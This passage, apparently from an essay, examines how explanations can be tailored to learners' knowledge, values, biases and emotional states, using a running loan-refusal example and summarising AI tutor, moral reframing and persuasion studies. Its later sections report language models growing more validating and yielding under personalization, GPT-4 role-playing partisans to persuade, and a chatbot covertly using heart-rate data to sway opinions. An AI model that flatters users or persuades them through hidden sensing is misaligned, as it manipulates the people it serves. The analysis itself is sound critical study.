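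AI tutors can now match expert human tutors on some material. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave students an hour of preparation for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, with either an AI tutor or an expert human tutor, while a control group watched unrelated videos. Among 2,383 participants, AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and the difference between AI and human tutors was under 1 point. The two were statistically equivalent overall and in the mathematical section, but the study couldn't establish equivalence in the verbal section. Both kinds of tutor had seen each student's mistakes on a first test. The study can't show how much that information helped, because no group spent the hour on GRE lessons chosen without it.

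### Learning styles

Some schools have tailored lessons to how learners like to learn. On this theory, a "visual" learner should get pictures and a "verbal" learner text. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out what evidence would support this. Researchers would have to sort learners by style, assign them at random to different methods, and give everyone the same test. The best method for one style would then have to differ from the best method for another.

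Suppose visual learners score 70 after a lesson with pictures and 60 after one with text. If verbal learners score 60 with pictures and 70 with text, the results support matching lessons to learning styles. If verbal learners also score 70 with pictures and 60 with text, the teacher should give everyone pictures and needn't ask about styles. The results of many studies that seem to support matching fit both cases.

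Pashler and colleagues found that people have preferences about how they study, but that the core evidence for matching instruction to those preferences was missing. Some studies with suitable methods had negative results. In one, Massa and Mayer found no support for giving different instruction to different types of learner, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010). Pashler and colleagues added that researchers had never tested many versions of learning-styles theory.

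Later evidence is slightly more favorable to matching instruction to learning styles. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found an average benefit from matching of about 0.3 SD, but only about a quarter of the learning measures showed the required pattern, in which learners of each style did better with the method matched to that style. They judged the benefit too small and too rare to justify widespread use.

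Under both expertise reversal and learning-styles theory, different learners need different lessons. But a test of prior knowledge measures something that affects how a person processes the lesson, while a learning-style questionnaire usually asks what the person enjoys. A lesson matched to those answers may well please the learner without teaching more, much as tailored film explanations may have left users more satisfied while helping them less.

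### AI tutors in classrooms

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms built some mathematics lessons around Gemini, Google's AI model, in a mode that guides students with questions. Test scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with the other classrooms, and students who were already strong gained most. The students worked in pairs on a shared device, so Gemini was usually adapting to two people at once. Teachers set the goals and led a class discussion afterwards, and the report describes their role as essential.

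Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee where students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what other research would lead us to expect from Khan Academy without the tutor. The website already used test results to choose exercises at each student's level. Khanmigo could have added help with particular misunderstandings, but students rarely asked, so it had little to diagnose them from. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

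In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at a large American public university, who taught 2,379 students in total, to have an AI tutor in their courses or not. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD). Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests to the tutor, and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7%.

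These trials tested whole tutors, along with the lessons, teachers and habits around them, so none of them isolates the effect of tailoring. A trial could do that by giving two groups the same AI tutor and the same amount of help, but basing the help each learner gets in one group on another learner's mistakes.

Even so, the trials suggest that it matters whether students do the work before getting help. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

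*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth trial consistent with this. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and most required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before getting answers. Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD, with no detectable change in students' satisfaction. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design the tools. That may be right, but instructors in Liu and colleagues' trial also had some control, since they chose the tutor's course materials and whether it taught directly or coached.

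### Teaching and indoctrination

A lesson can raise test scores and still leave students unable to question what they learned. Philosophers of education have tried to distinguish teaching from indoctrination by the content taught, the teacher's method and intention, and the result.

Defining indoctrination by its content, as passing on doctrines that lack good evidence, leaves out how they are taught. A teacher can explain a party's official ideology without asking anyone to believe it, or drill pupils in evolution so that they would never consider an objection.

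Teaching method seems a better guide to whether someone is being indoctrinated, because indoctrinators often rely on repetition and punish questions. But repetition alone isn't a sign of indoctrination, since most children learn multiplication tables that way and few people object.

Perhaps an indoctrinator is someone who intends pupils to hold a belief regardless of the evidence. This definition covers the propagandist but not the sincere believer who passes on a dogma and thinks the reasons for it are good. It would also be hard to apply to a computer tutor.

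The remaining option is to look at how the learner ends up holding the belief. Harvey Siegel, in *Educating Reason* (1988), argues that indoctrinated people hold beliefs without regard to evidence and can't properly evaluate them. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, in a 2009 handbook chapter, focus on closed-mindedness, which they see as being unable or unwilling to give reasons due weight because of emotional attachment to a belief. But outcomes aren't a perfect guide to what the teacher did. Some pupils become dogmatic despite open-minded teaching, and a failed attempt at indoctrination still seems wrong.

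This suggests that teaching should leave the learner able to assess what they were taught and reject it. The customer who has learned to calculate compound interest meets this criterion because she could find a mistake in her tutor's work, which the snowball analogy alone wouldn't let her do.

The criterion is too strict if it requires everyone to check everything personally. Hardly anyone can check the evidence for a new drug, but people can still learn how researchers test drugs, who would notice a mistake, and what would be a reason to stop trusting the experts.

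Requiring that the learner be able to check is too weak if "able" means only that nothing prevents checking. The preschoolers who saw an adult demonstrate a squeaking toy were able to look for its other functions, but a full lesson made them look less. Mara can still find her right to a review on page three of the letter that discourages her. So the learner also needs some inclination to question, and a reason to think that questions are welcome.

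A more basic objection is that young children can't assess reasons at all. A parent who tells a two-year-old not to touch the stove can't wait until the child understands burns. If every belief a child acquires without reasons counts as indoctrination, all upbringing is indoctrination. Siegel replies that instilling a belief without reasons isn't indoctrination if the teacher encourages the child to ask for reasons and provides them once the child can understand. On this view, adults should gradually stop relying on their authority.

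The reply works well for the stove, because an older child can learn about heat and see that the rule was sensible. It works less well for beliefs that lead a child to dismiss objections to them. A child who has learned that critics of the family's religion or party are liars will discount their arguments later, even if the parents eventually invite discussion. Teachers who rely on a promise to give reasons later should therefore avoid teaching anything early that would impair the child's ability to judge those reasons.

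### Simplifications that are false

Teachers also tell learners things that aren't true, and much of primary school wouldn't count as teaching if every statement had to be true. For example, a teacher may tell a six-year-old that you can't take 5 from 3, and a few years later the same school teaches that the answer is −2.

Some evidence suggests that starting with an incomplete picture helps. In the last row of the table above, novices did better when they learned the parts of a topic separately before seeing how the parts interact. Teachers had left the interactions out at first because too many would have overloaded a beginner. This supports leaving things out for a while, but it doesn't show that false statements are harmless.

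Multiplying the monthly rate by 12 to get the yearly rate is a false simplification that does little harm when rates are low. At 0.5% a month it gives 6% a year instead of the true 6.2%, but at 5% a month it gives 60% instead of almost 80%. A teacher can reasonably start with the rule if the class is working with low rates and will soon learn that the rule is inaccurate at high ones. Pupils can then see the error by calculating a year at 5% month by month.

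A lender that gives its customers the same rule, however, profits if they never take the next lesson, and they may never take it. The rule always understates the cost of compound interest, most of all for customers with the most expensive loans.

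## Adapting to what a person values

A customer who can calculate compound interest can work out what a loan would cost, but whether the loan is worth the cost depends on what else she wants the money for. An explainer who knows what she wants can use that to inform her or to make up a reason she will like.

Suppose Mara's lender can see that she puts 150 a month into an account for her daughter's college fees, and that the loan she asked for would also have cost 150 a month. The lender could give the real reason for the refusal, that her 46% is over the 40% limit, and add that the repayments would have equalled her monthly saving for her daughter. Or it could tell her that it refused the loan to protect her daughter's education. The comparison with her savings accurately describes a consequence of the loan that bears on something she cares about. The claim about protecting her daughter is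 false, because the lender would have refused a childless applicant with the same 46%, and would have lent to Mara at 38% even if she had then stopped saving.

An operative reason is one that helped to produce a decision. A merely acceptable reason is one that played no part but that the listener would consider a good ground for the decision. The difference matters because Mara may act on what the lender tells her. If she thinks the college fees were the reason, she might write back that her brother has offered to pay them, which would change nothing. If she knows about the limit, she can try to get under it or challenge the lender's figures.

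Even a true statement about a consequence can mislead if it is put in the wrong place. In a refusal letter, a reader will take whatever follows "we have refused your application" as part of the reason. The lender can prevent this by telling Mara that her savings played no part in the decision. It can also tell her that the 40% limit applies to everyone, which does explain why she got no exception. But if the lender uses a single limit because it is cheap to run, and tells her it does so out of fairness, it has given her an acceptable reason instead of the real one.

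### What a patient would want to know

The best argument for using the listener's values to choose which consequences to mention is that every explanation leaves most of them out. Explainers who don't use the listener's values will use their own or guess at the average person's. Someone who never hears about a consequence she cares about may decide badly by her own standards, even if everything she heard was true.

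The UK Supreme Court's main judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015) gave this idea legal force for British doctors. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have larger babies and face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan didn't mention shoulder dystocia. She thought the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small, and she testified that if she raised such risks, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she believed was not in the mothers' interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes, which caused cerebral palsy.

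The lower courts considered whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted McLellan's silence. Expert witnesses for the health board said it would, and Montgomery lost. The Supreme Court found in her favour and replaced the test. A doctor must now take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risk of a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Kerr and Reed add that a percentage alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because the risk's importance also depends on how it would affect the patient's life. A pianist, for example, may care far more than most patients about a 1% risk of a stiff finger.

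McLellan correctly predicted that Montgomery would choose a caesarean if she knew the risk, so she did not mention it. Under the new test, a doctor who makes the same prediction must disclose the risk. McLellan's prediction also helped Montgomery win, because the court relied on it to conclude that Montgomery would probably have had a caesarean, in which case her son would have been born unharmed.

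A doctor who chooses which risks to discuss based on a patient's values can still steer her decision, even if everything the doctor says is true and relevant to those values. Suppose a woman says she hopes for a natural birth. Her doctor, who also prefers one, talks at length about recovering from a caesarean and mentions shoulder dystocia, a risk of vaginal birth, only in passing.

Because the test joins its two conditions with "or", a doctor's knowledge of the patient can add risks to the list but can't remove any that a reasonable person would want to hear about. The exceptions are narrow. A patient may say she would rather not discuss the risks, an emergency may leave no time, or the doctor may reasonably think the information would seriously harm her health. Kerr and Reed say that doctors must not use this last exception to stop a patient from making a choice they think is bad for her.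 A doctor may recommend an option and explain why it is medically better, once the patient knows the considerations on each side. The judgment accepts that explaining risks well takes skill, but doctors still choose the order, tone and emphasis, so the test is much better at preventing them from steering patients by leaving risks out than by stressing some over others.

Lady Hale, who agreed with Kerr and Reed in a separate opinion, also suspected that McLellan's remark that caesareans were not in the mothers' interests reflected a belief that vaginal birth was in some way morally preferable, rather than a purely medical judgement. If Hale was right, a patient who heard only that caesareans were medically unwise would have been given an acceptable reason but not the real one, which was a value she might not share.

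A similar rule for lenders would work fairly well for Mara's letters. Almost anyone refused a loan would want to know about a right to a review, so the lender would have to mention it prominently in every letter. If the lender knew that Mara was about to start a better-paid job, it would also have to tell her that an income of 3,450 would bring her within the limit. Knowing that she rarely complains would not justify leaving anything out.

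### Arguing from premises you don't share

A speaker sometimes goes further and argues from the listener's values without sharing them. The political philosopher John Rawls called this "reasoning from conjecture". He had in mind citizens whose religious or moral doctrines seem to conflict with liberal democracy. The speaker starts from what such a person believes and tries to show that it supports, or at least permits, a liberal conclusion.

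In *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (2018), Wong quotes Rawls's conditions for conjecture. It must be "sincere and not manipulative", and speakers must explain their intentions openly and say that they don't assert the premises they are arguing from. Wong's example is a 2015 speech by Bernie Sanders, a secular Jewish senator, at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and told the audience that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible.

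Clayton and Stevens object that this kind of argument tends to look disingenuous. A liberal politician who interprets scripture for believers wants a liberal conclusion and will probably favour whichever reading supports it. Clayton and Stevens would leave the task to liberal members of the believers' own faith. Wong replies that starting with a view is insincere only if the speaker hides it, and that the speaker must also be willing to change their mind if the listener has the better argument.

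Clayton and Stevens accept that honest conjecture requires speakers to be open about their beliefs and willing to revise them. But they argue that a speaker can meet these conditions and still seem biased, arrogant, insincere or ignorant. Admitting disbelief may even make things worse, since the listener may wonder what else the speaker privately thinks of their religion. This is a good reason to expect outsiders to persuade fewer people, but it doesn't show that an outsider who meets Rawls's conditions is manipulating anyone.

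The worry about disrespect is harder to dismiss. Suppose Mara belongs to a church that discourages debt. A loan officer openly tells her that he doesn't share her faith, but that on its teaching she should welcome the refusal. He may be right, but he probably knows little about her church, and she only asked about a loan. Schwartzman defends reasoning from conjecture against objections that it is insincere, that it is culturally imperialist, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a doctrine. According to Clayton and Stevens, he replies that speakers can show they have studied the doctrine, and that a doctrine nobody can explain to outsiders is a poor basis for political power. Neither reply helps the loan officer, because he hasn't studied Mara's faith and she isn't trying to impose it on anyone.

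Some liberals would ask for less sincerity than Rawls did. *Motive Matters* describes a view on which people in public debate need only offer publicly acceptable reasons, whatever they privately believe. This is fairly plausible for debates about laws, because a voter can assess an argument for a tax without knowing whether the speaker supports the tax for some other reason. But the view doesn't apply to explanations of decisions. Mara asked why the lender refused her, and even a good argument that the refusal was sensible doesn't answer that question.

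### Moral reframing

Campaigners also argue from their audience's values, usually without Rawls's admissions. Psychologists call this moral reframing when the campaigner appeals to those values to argue for something the audience tends to oppose. Much of the research uses moral foundations theory, according to which American liberals focus more than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives more than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity. *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that conservatives supported environmental laws more after a message about contamination and purity than after one about harm.

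The pair later tested other issues, including military spending. They gave each of 306 volunteers one of two short articles in favour of keeping it high. One appealed to loyalty and authority, arguing that the military unifies Americans and ensures that their country is the greatest in the world. The other appealed to fairness, arguing that the military gives disadvantaged people a way out of poverty and a chance of equal standing. Liberals who read the fairness article supported military spending 0.52 points more, on a scale from 1 to 5, than liberals who read the other article. Conservatives responded about equally to both. The fairness article also made liberals more likely to say that the military reduces inequality, and this change in belief statistically accounted for part of the article's effect on their support for spending.

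In similar experiments on health care, same-sex marriage and making English the official language, reframing gained 0.26 to 0.58 points with its intended audience, though the smallest gain was statistically uncertain. The estimates for "conservatives" describe people only a little right of centre. In the health care and marriage experiments, they apply to someone at 4.7 or 4.9 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative.

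The technique has also worked against candidates. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (2018), conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading criticism of him based on loyalty than after reading criticism based on fairness. Liberals supported Hillary Clinton less when the criticism was based on fairness. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) cites a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues that came closer to tailoring for individuals. Conversations about abortion were adapted to the values each person had expressed, and they made people more favourable to abortion.

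Later results on climate change are weaker:

- Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, first repeated tests of three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuade. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Effects differed little between the parties, which is a problem for any theory that predicts larger effects on a targeted group.
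- Voit and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment that had presented environmental protection in terms of conservative values. This framing didn't close the gap between liberals and conservatives, and the replication database entry FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* lists the result as a failure to replicate.
- *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025), with 699 Turkish speakers, partially replicated Feinberg and Willer's original finding.

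For comparison, the 0.52-point gain on military spending is 13% of the scale's full range. The issues and measures differ, but it would be unwise to expect effects that large from a typical reframed message.

Whether a reframed message is honest depends on what it claims. Whether military service helps poor people is a factual question, and a liberal who had never considered it may have learned something relevant. In the reframed article on health care, conservatives read that more uninsured people would mean more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. Untreated infections do spread, so the warning has some truth, but the wording also encourages disgust at the people the policy is meant to help.

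People who might use the technique seem to notice that the reasons aren't their own. When earlier studies asked people to write something that would persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla instead gave 249 American liberals two ready-made environmental messages and asked which they would present to a conservative group. Most (73%) picked the one based on conservative values, mainly because they thought it would work better. Those who rejected it wanted to be true to their own beliefs. Overall, participants felt the liberal message fitted their integrity better, whichever one they had picked. They had no option to present the conservative message and admit that their own reasons were different, as Rawls would have required.

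### GPT-4 in a partisan voice

An AI model can write in the voice of either party without this discomfort. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how much this adds to persuasiveness, using GPT-4, a model from 2023. The 4,955 Americans in the study included almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Everyone outside the control group read three messages, on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportation, and then rated their support for each position.

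For some messages, the researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, without mentioning a party. For others, they asked it for a persuasive argument of the same length. The table compares messages in the voice of the reader's own party with the alternatives. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale, and a positive number means the matching voice was more persuasive.

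| Matching partisan voice compared with | Messages arguing for a position | Messages arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 message | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4 in the other party's voice | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Message by a political consultant | +4.2 | +1.1 |

Only the 4.2-point advantage over consultants was statistically significant, so role-play had no detectable benefit over a plain request. The plain messages also beat the consultants' messages, by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. GPT-4's strong performance therefore didn't depend on the partisan voice. However, all eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4's advantage over them appeared only on right-leaning positions.

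The matching voice did clearly better than the other party's voice on two issues: claims that elections are rigged (by 4.3 points) and arguments against vaccine mandates (by 3.7 points). On vaccine mandates, it did no better than the plain message, which suggests that the other party's voice put readers off more than the matching one persuaded them.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have represented the parties' values poorly or stereotypically. Readers identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time. The result may not hold for newer models, and party is a crude guide to what an individual values. The researchers also note that real influence campaigns could repeatedly test and refine their messages and openly signal party membership.

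As a form of argument, this role-play is nearly the opposite of reasoning from conjecture. GPT-4 had instructions to take on a partisan's beliefs, argue for positions that the party doesn't usually hold, and try to pass as human. Someone following Rawls would have to disclose all of that.

### What can be checked

The simplest, though only partial, way to distinguish informing people from inventing reasons for them is to check whether the value-based statement is true. Mara's bank records, for example, will show whether the loan repayments would have matched her savings.

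The next check is whether the reason affected the decision. If software made the decision, an auditor can change one fact in Mara's file and run the software again. It still refuses her when the auditor removes her daughter's college fund, but approves her when the auditor lowers her debt payments from 1,380 to 1,200, so the refusal depended on her debts and not on the fund.

This method can miss an operative reason when either of two would be enough on its own. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has recently missed a payment, and Mara has. She would still be refused if only one problem were corrected, so neither would seem to matter. The auditor has to change both together as well as each separately. The auditor also can't learn why the limit is 40% by rerunning the file. That requires records from when the lender set it, which might refer to expected losses but not to protecting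 customers. Likewise, when a person makes the decision, notes written before anyone asked for an explanation are better evidence than what that person says later.

The last check is whether the speaker would admit that the reasons they offer differ from their own. An auditor can ask the lender to add "this played no part in our decision" after each value-based statement. The comparison with Mara's savings still makes sense with that addition, but "We refused the loan to protect your daughter's education" contradicts it. Researchers could test reframed messages the same way, by adding "these are not my own reasons" for half of the readers and measuring how much persuasive effect is left.

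A letter can pass all these checks and still steer the reader. Suppose Mara wanted the loan to repair the car she drives to work. The lender gives the real reason for its decision, then adds that the repayments would have equalled her college savings, though this played no part in the decision. It doesn't mention that without the car she could lose the income that pays for both. Catching that omission would take a rule like the one in *Montgomery*, which requires the speaker to cover what a reasonable person in Mara's position would want to know.

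## Adapting to biases, beliefs and passing states

Mara's lender may know that she misreads percentages, that she already thinks banks are unfair, or that she is anxious today. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction, so anyone who knows a person's bias can roughly predict their mistakes. An explainer can use this knowledge to correct the bias, offset it by steering the person towards a better choice, or profit from it.

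### Correcting, offsetting and exploiting

Suppose the lender's fraud software flags 90% of fraudulent applications and 10% of honest ones, and 1% of all applications are fraudulent. The software flags Mara's application. A loan officer who misreads the first percentage will think there is a 90% chance that Mara is a fraudster.

A colleague can correct this by replacing the percentages with counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies. Of 1,000 applicants, 10 are fraudulent, and the software flags 9 of them. The other 990 are honest, and the software flags 99 of them. So 9 of the 108 flagged applicants, or one in 12, are fraudulent. The officer can now do the same calculation for any other test.

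The lender could instead leave the officer's belief alone and change the screen, so that a flagged application opens on "ask for a payslip" rather than "reject". This is a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people towards one of them without removing the others. The officer will probably reject fewer honest applicants, while still believing that most of the people he sees are frauds.

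The company that sells the software can profit from the mistake by truthfully advertising that its product catches 90% of frauds and letting lenders assume that 90% of its flags are right.

Many businesses profit from inattention in a similar way. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 in mandatory fees, and a company that promotes an expensive credit card by stressing its low introductory rate.

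### One offer in two frames

Framing means choosing among descriptions of the same facts. Say Mara disputes a charge of 3,000, and the lender offers to cancel 1,000 of it. She can accept or go to an arbitrator, who cancels the whole charge in a quarter of such cases and none of it in the rest. If she accepts, she owes 2,000. If she goes to the arbitrator, she owes nothing a quarter of the time and 3,000 otherwise, which averages 2,250.

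Suppose she tends to take the sure thing when she hears about savings, and to gamble when she hears about debts. The lender then has three ways to use what it knows:

| Use of the bias | What the lender tells her | Her likely choice | What she owes on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Accepting leaves you owing 2,000. Arbitration gives you a one-in-four chance of owing nothing. | Arbitration | 2,250 |
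| Offset | Accepting saves you 1,000 for certain. Arbitration has a three-in-four chance of saving you nothing. | Accept | 2,000 |
| Correct | Both descriptions, with the average for each option | Depends on her | 2,000 or 2,250 |

All of these statements are true. Ignoring the cost of arbitration, the exploitative wording gains the lender 250 per customer on average, and the offsetting wording gains the customer the same amount.

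The offsetting message helps Mara only as long as the lender is right about which option is better. If the arbitrator starts cancelling half of all charges, arbitration leaves her owing 1,500 on average. A lender that keeps using the old wording now costs her 500. If it had shown her the calculation, she could redo it with the new figure.

The lender also has to assume that Mara wants to owe as little as possible on average. But she might have a reason to gamble, for instance if she will lose her flat unless the whole charge disappears. Correcting the bias leaves that judgement to her. However, she then has to follow the arithmetic, and she may still feel drawn to the gamble afterwards.

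### Nudging by explanation

One argument for nudging is that every explanation has an order and an emphasis. A lender describing the settlement offer has to mention either the saving or the remaining debt first, so it may as well choose the order that helps the customer. Sunstein adds that a manipulative act can be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, make a similar argument about explainable AI (XAI), which gives reasons for its outputs. Showing people every available explanation can overload them, so they propose that the system select the explanations that will lead people to better decisions, while leaving them free to disagree. They expect this freedom to protect people when the AI is wrong.

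The researchers re-analysed data from a stock-trading game in which 51 people each had one million virtual yen to invest over 45 days. A support system predicted prices and gave reasons to expect a rise, a fall or little change. A separate AI model set a target for how much stock to hold each day. To move people towards the target, a robot stressed some of the reasons by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes. It used a learned model of users' behaviour to choose which reasons to stress.

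Following the target exactly would have earned 90,000 yen, while staying fully invested throughout would have lost 32,500. Fukuchi and Yamada sorted the players into four groups by their trading patterns. Sixteen people stayed close to the target and did best. Ten traded cautiously and came second. Fourteen broadly followed the target but reacted too slowly when it dropped, which cost them money. Eleven traded against the target for the first half of the game and did worst.

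This is weak evidence that the robot helped anyone. The target strategy was profitable, so people who traded that way by chance would have done well even if they had ignored the robot. The analysis doesn't compare them with people who heard the same reasons without the selective emphasis. Fukuchi and Yamada also treat the variety of trading patterns as a sign that people kept their freedom of choice, but responses to exploitation vary too, as when only some guests notice the hotel's extra fees.

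A more basic objection is that a nudge manages a person's judgement without improving it. The robot stresses the reasons for a fall when the system predicts that this will bring an investor closer to the target, but she will probably think it stresses them because they are the strongest. After 45 days she may have made money without getting any better at weighing reasons. Researchers could test this by having people trade afterwards without the robot.

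She would also find it hard to notice a mistake by the AI, because the emphasis would then favour the wrong reasons. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that they would need to test a less reliable AI to learn whether people can avoid its errors. They suggest stronger nudges for users who react slowly and weaker ones for users who resist. That might raise earnings, but it wouldn't answer the objection, because the system would still choose its emphasis for its effect on what people do.

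The objection matters most for decisions that people make repeatedly and could learn to make well. A loan officer who reviews flagged applications every day has time to learn about natural frequencies, while a driver about to hit a wall just needs a loud alarm.

### Adapting manner and adapting claims

An explainer can also adapt to what the listener already believes. Language models tend to agree with and validate users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tests whether models do this more when they know something about the user.

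Kelley and Riedl distinguish two kinds of adaptation. Affective alignment changes the model's manner, including its warmth, sympathy and tone. Epistemic alignment changes its claims, such as when it adopts the user's beliefs or abandons its own position. If Mara is angry and convinced that the lender discriminated against her, a gentler letter adapts its manner, while a letter that agrees she is probably right just because she feels strongly adapts its claims. Kelley and Riedl think personalization should ideally change only the manner.

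Kelley and Riedl tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five datasets. They attached user profiles to the prompts at random and didn't tell the models how to use them. Each profile was a short self-description of an invented user, covering things like age, education and personality. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each answer with one written without a profile.

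The table shows how often the judge chose the answer written with a profile, averaged over the nine models. A figure of 50% means the profile made no difference.

| Task | More emotional validation | More hedging | Measures meant to capture claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | Accepted the user's framing more: 26.8% |
| Judging a user who was at fault | 63.8% | 68.3% | Accepted the user's framing more: 50.9%; held the user more responsible: 50.3% |
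| Debate | – | – | More open and less confident: 70.4% |

Profiles generally made the models more validating. The increase was statistically significant in six of the nine models for advice and in seven for moral judgement.

When giving advice, eight of the nine models challenged the user's view of the problem significantly more often if they had a user profile. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence, because the models used the person's traits to offer a different diagnosis. But the profiles were random, so they contained no information about the real person who asked. If a model reads that someone is anxious and decides that anxiety is the real problem, it has challenged the user's view without learning anything about the situation.

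The debate result is also hard to interpret. Kelley and Riedl treat openness as part of what a model claims, but they told the judge to look for words like "might" and "perhaps", questions, and acknowledgements of the other side. A model could do all of that without changing its position, so the measure partly captures how the model phrases its argument.

Their longer debates show more directly whether a model gives way. Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds against a second copy of itself. The defender reversed its position more often as the rounds went on. Giving it a profile of its opponent didn't significantly change how often it did so, but it gave way significantly more when the opponent's arguments drew heavily on invented personal experience, relationships and feelings.

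The same pattern appeared when simulated users wanted something that conflicted with their long-term goals. The model increasingly gave in to the users' immediate wishes. Deeply personal appeals made this worse, but a profile alone did not. On law and philosophy exam questions, profiles didn't systematically make the nine models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer.

Some control tests support the idea that personal information itself matters. In one-reply debates, a profile-length passage about Washington, DC, had no detectable effect on Qwen3 235B's openness, but one or two sentences of only demographic details raised it substantially.

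All the users were simulated, and real people may not separate an answer's manner from its claims as neatly as Kelley and Riedl do. The researchers concede that someone may take a warm, hesitant answer as agreement. If Mara's letter repeatedly tells her that her anger is understandable, she may conclude that the lender admits it treated her unfairly.

### Reading a passing state

A bias may last for years, but stress or tiredness can pass within an hour. Suppose a lender's chatbot detects that Mara is stressed while choosing a loan. It could suggest that she decide tomorrow, when she can think more clearly. It could also offset the stress by putting the cheapest loan first, or exploit it by telling her the offer ends in an hour.

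*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives data from a person's body. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four 6-to-8-minute conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen from a list. The topics included AI ethics, education and social media.

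The chatbot received the data in two of the four conversations, one in each half of the session. The data came with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations. Halfway through the session, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size.

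Before this disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Wei and colleagues also asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). On average, people shifted 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale in conversations with the data, but the confidence interval was 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

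These results don't show that the chatbot understood anyone's emotions. When it had the data, it also had extra instructions, and it behaved differently in ways that may have little to do with the person's state. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the data, and the conversations were slightly shorter. It may have been more persuasive simply because it made more statements and asked fewer questions. An experiment could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another participant's heart rate. If it were just as persuasive, its success wouldn't depend on detecting the state of the person it was talking to.

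Persuasiveness ratings dropped after the disclosure, but because it always came halfway through, Wei and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of having already sat through two debates. Opinions moved about as much in the second half as in the first. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

The sample was also small and university-based, and each conversation was on a different topic. The study is a reason to take hidden sensing seriously, but its figures are a poor guide to how much sensing would help a persuader in other settings.

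### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

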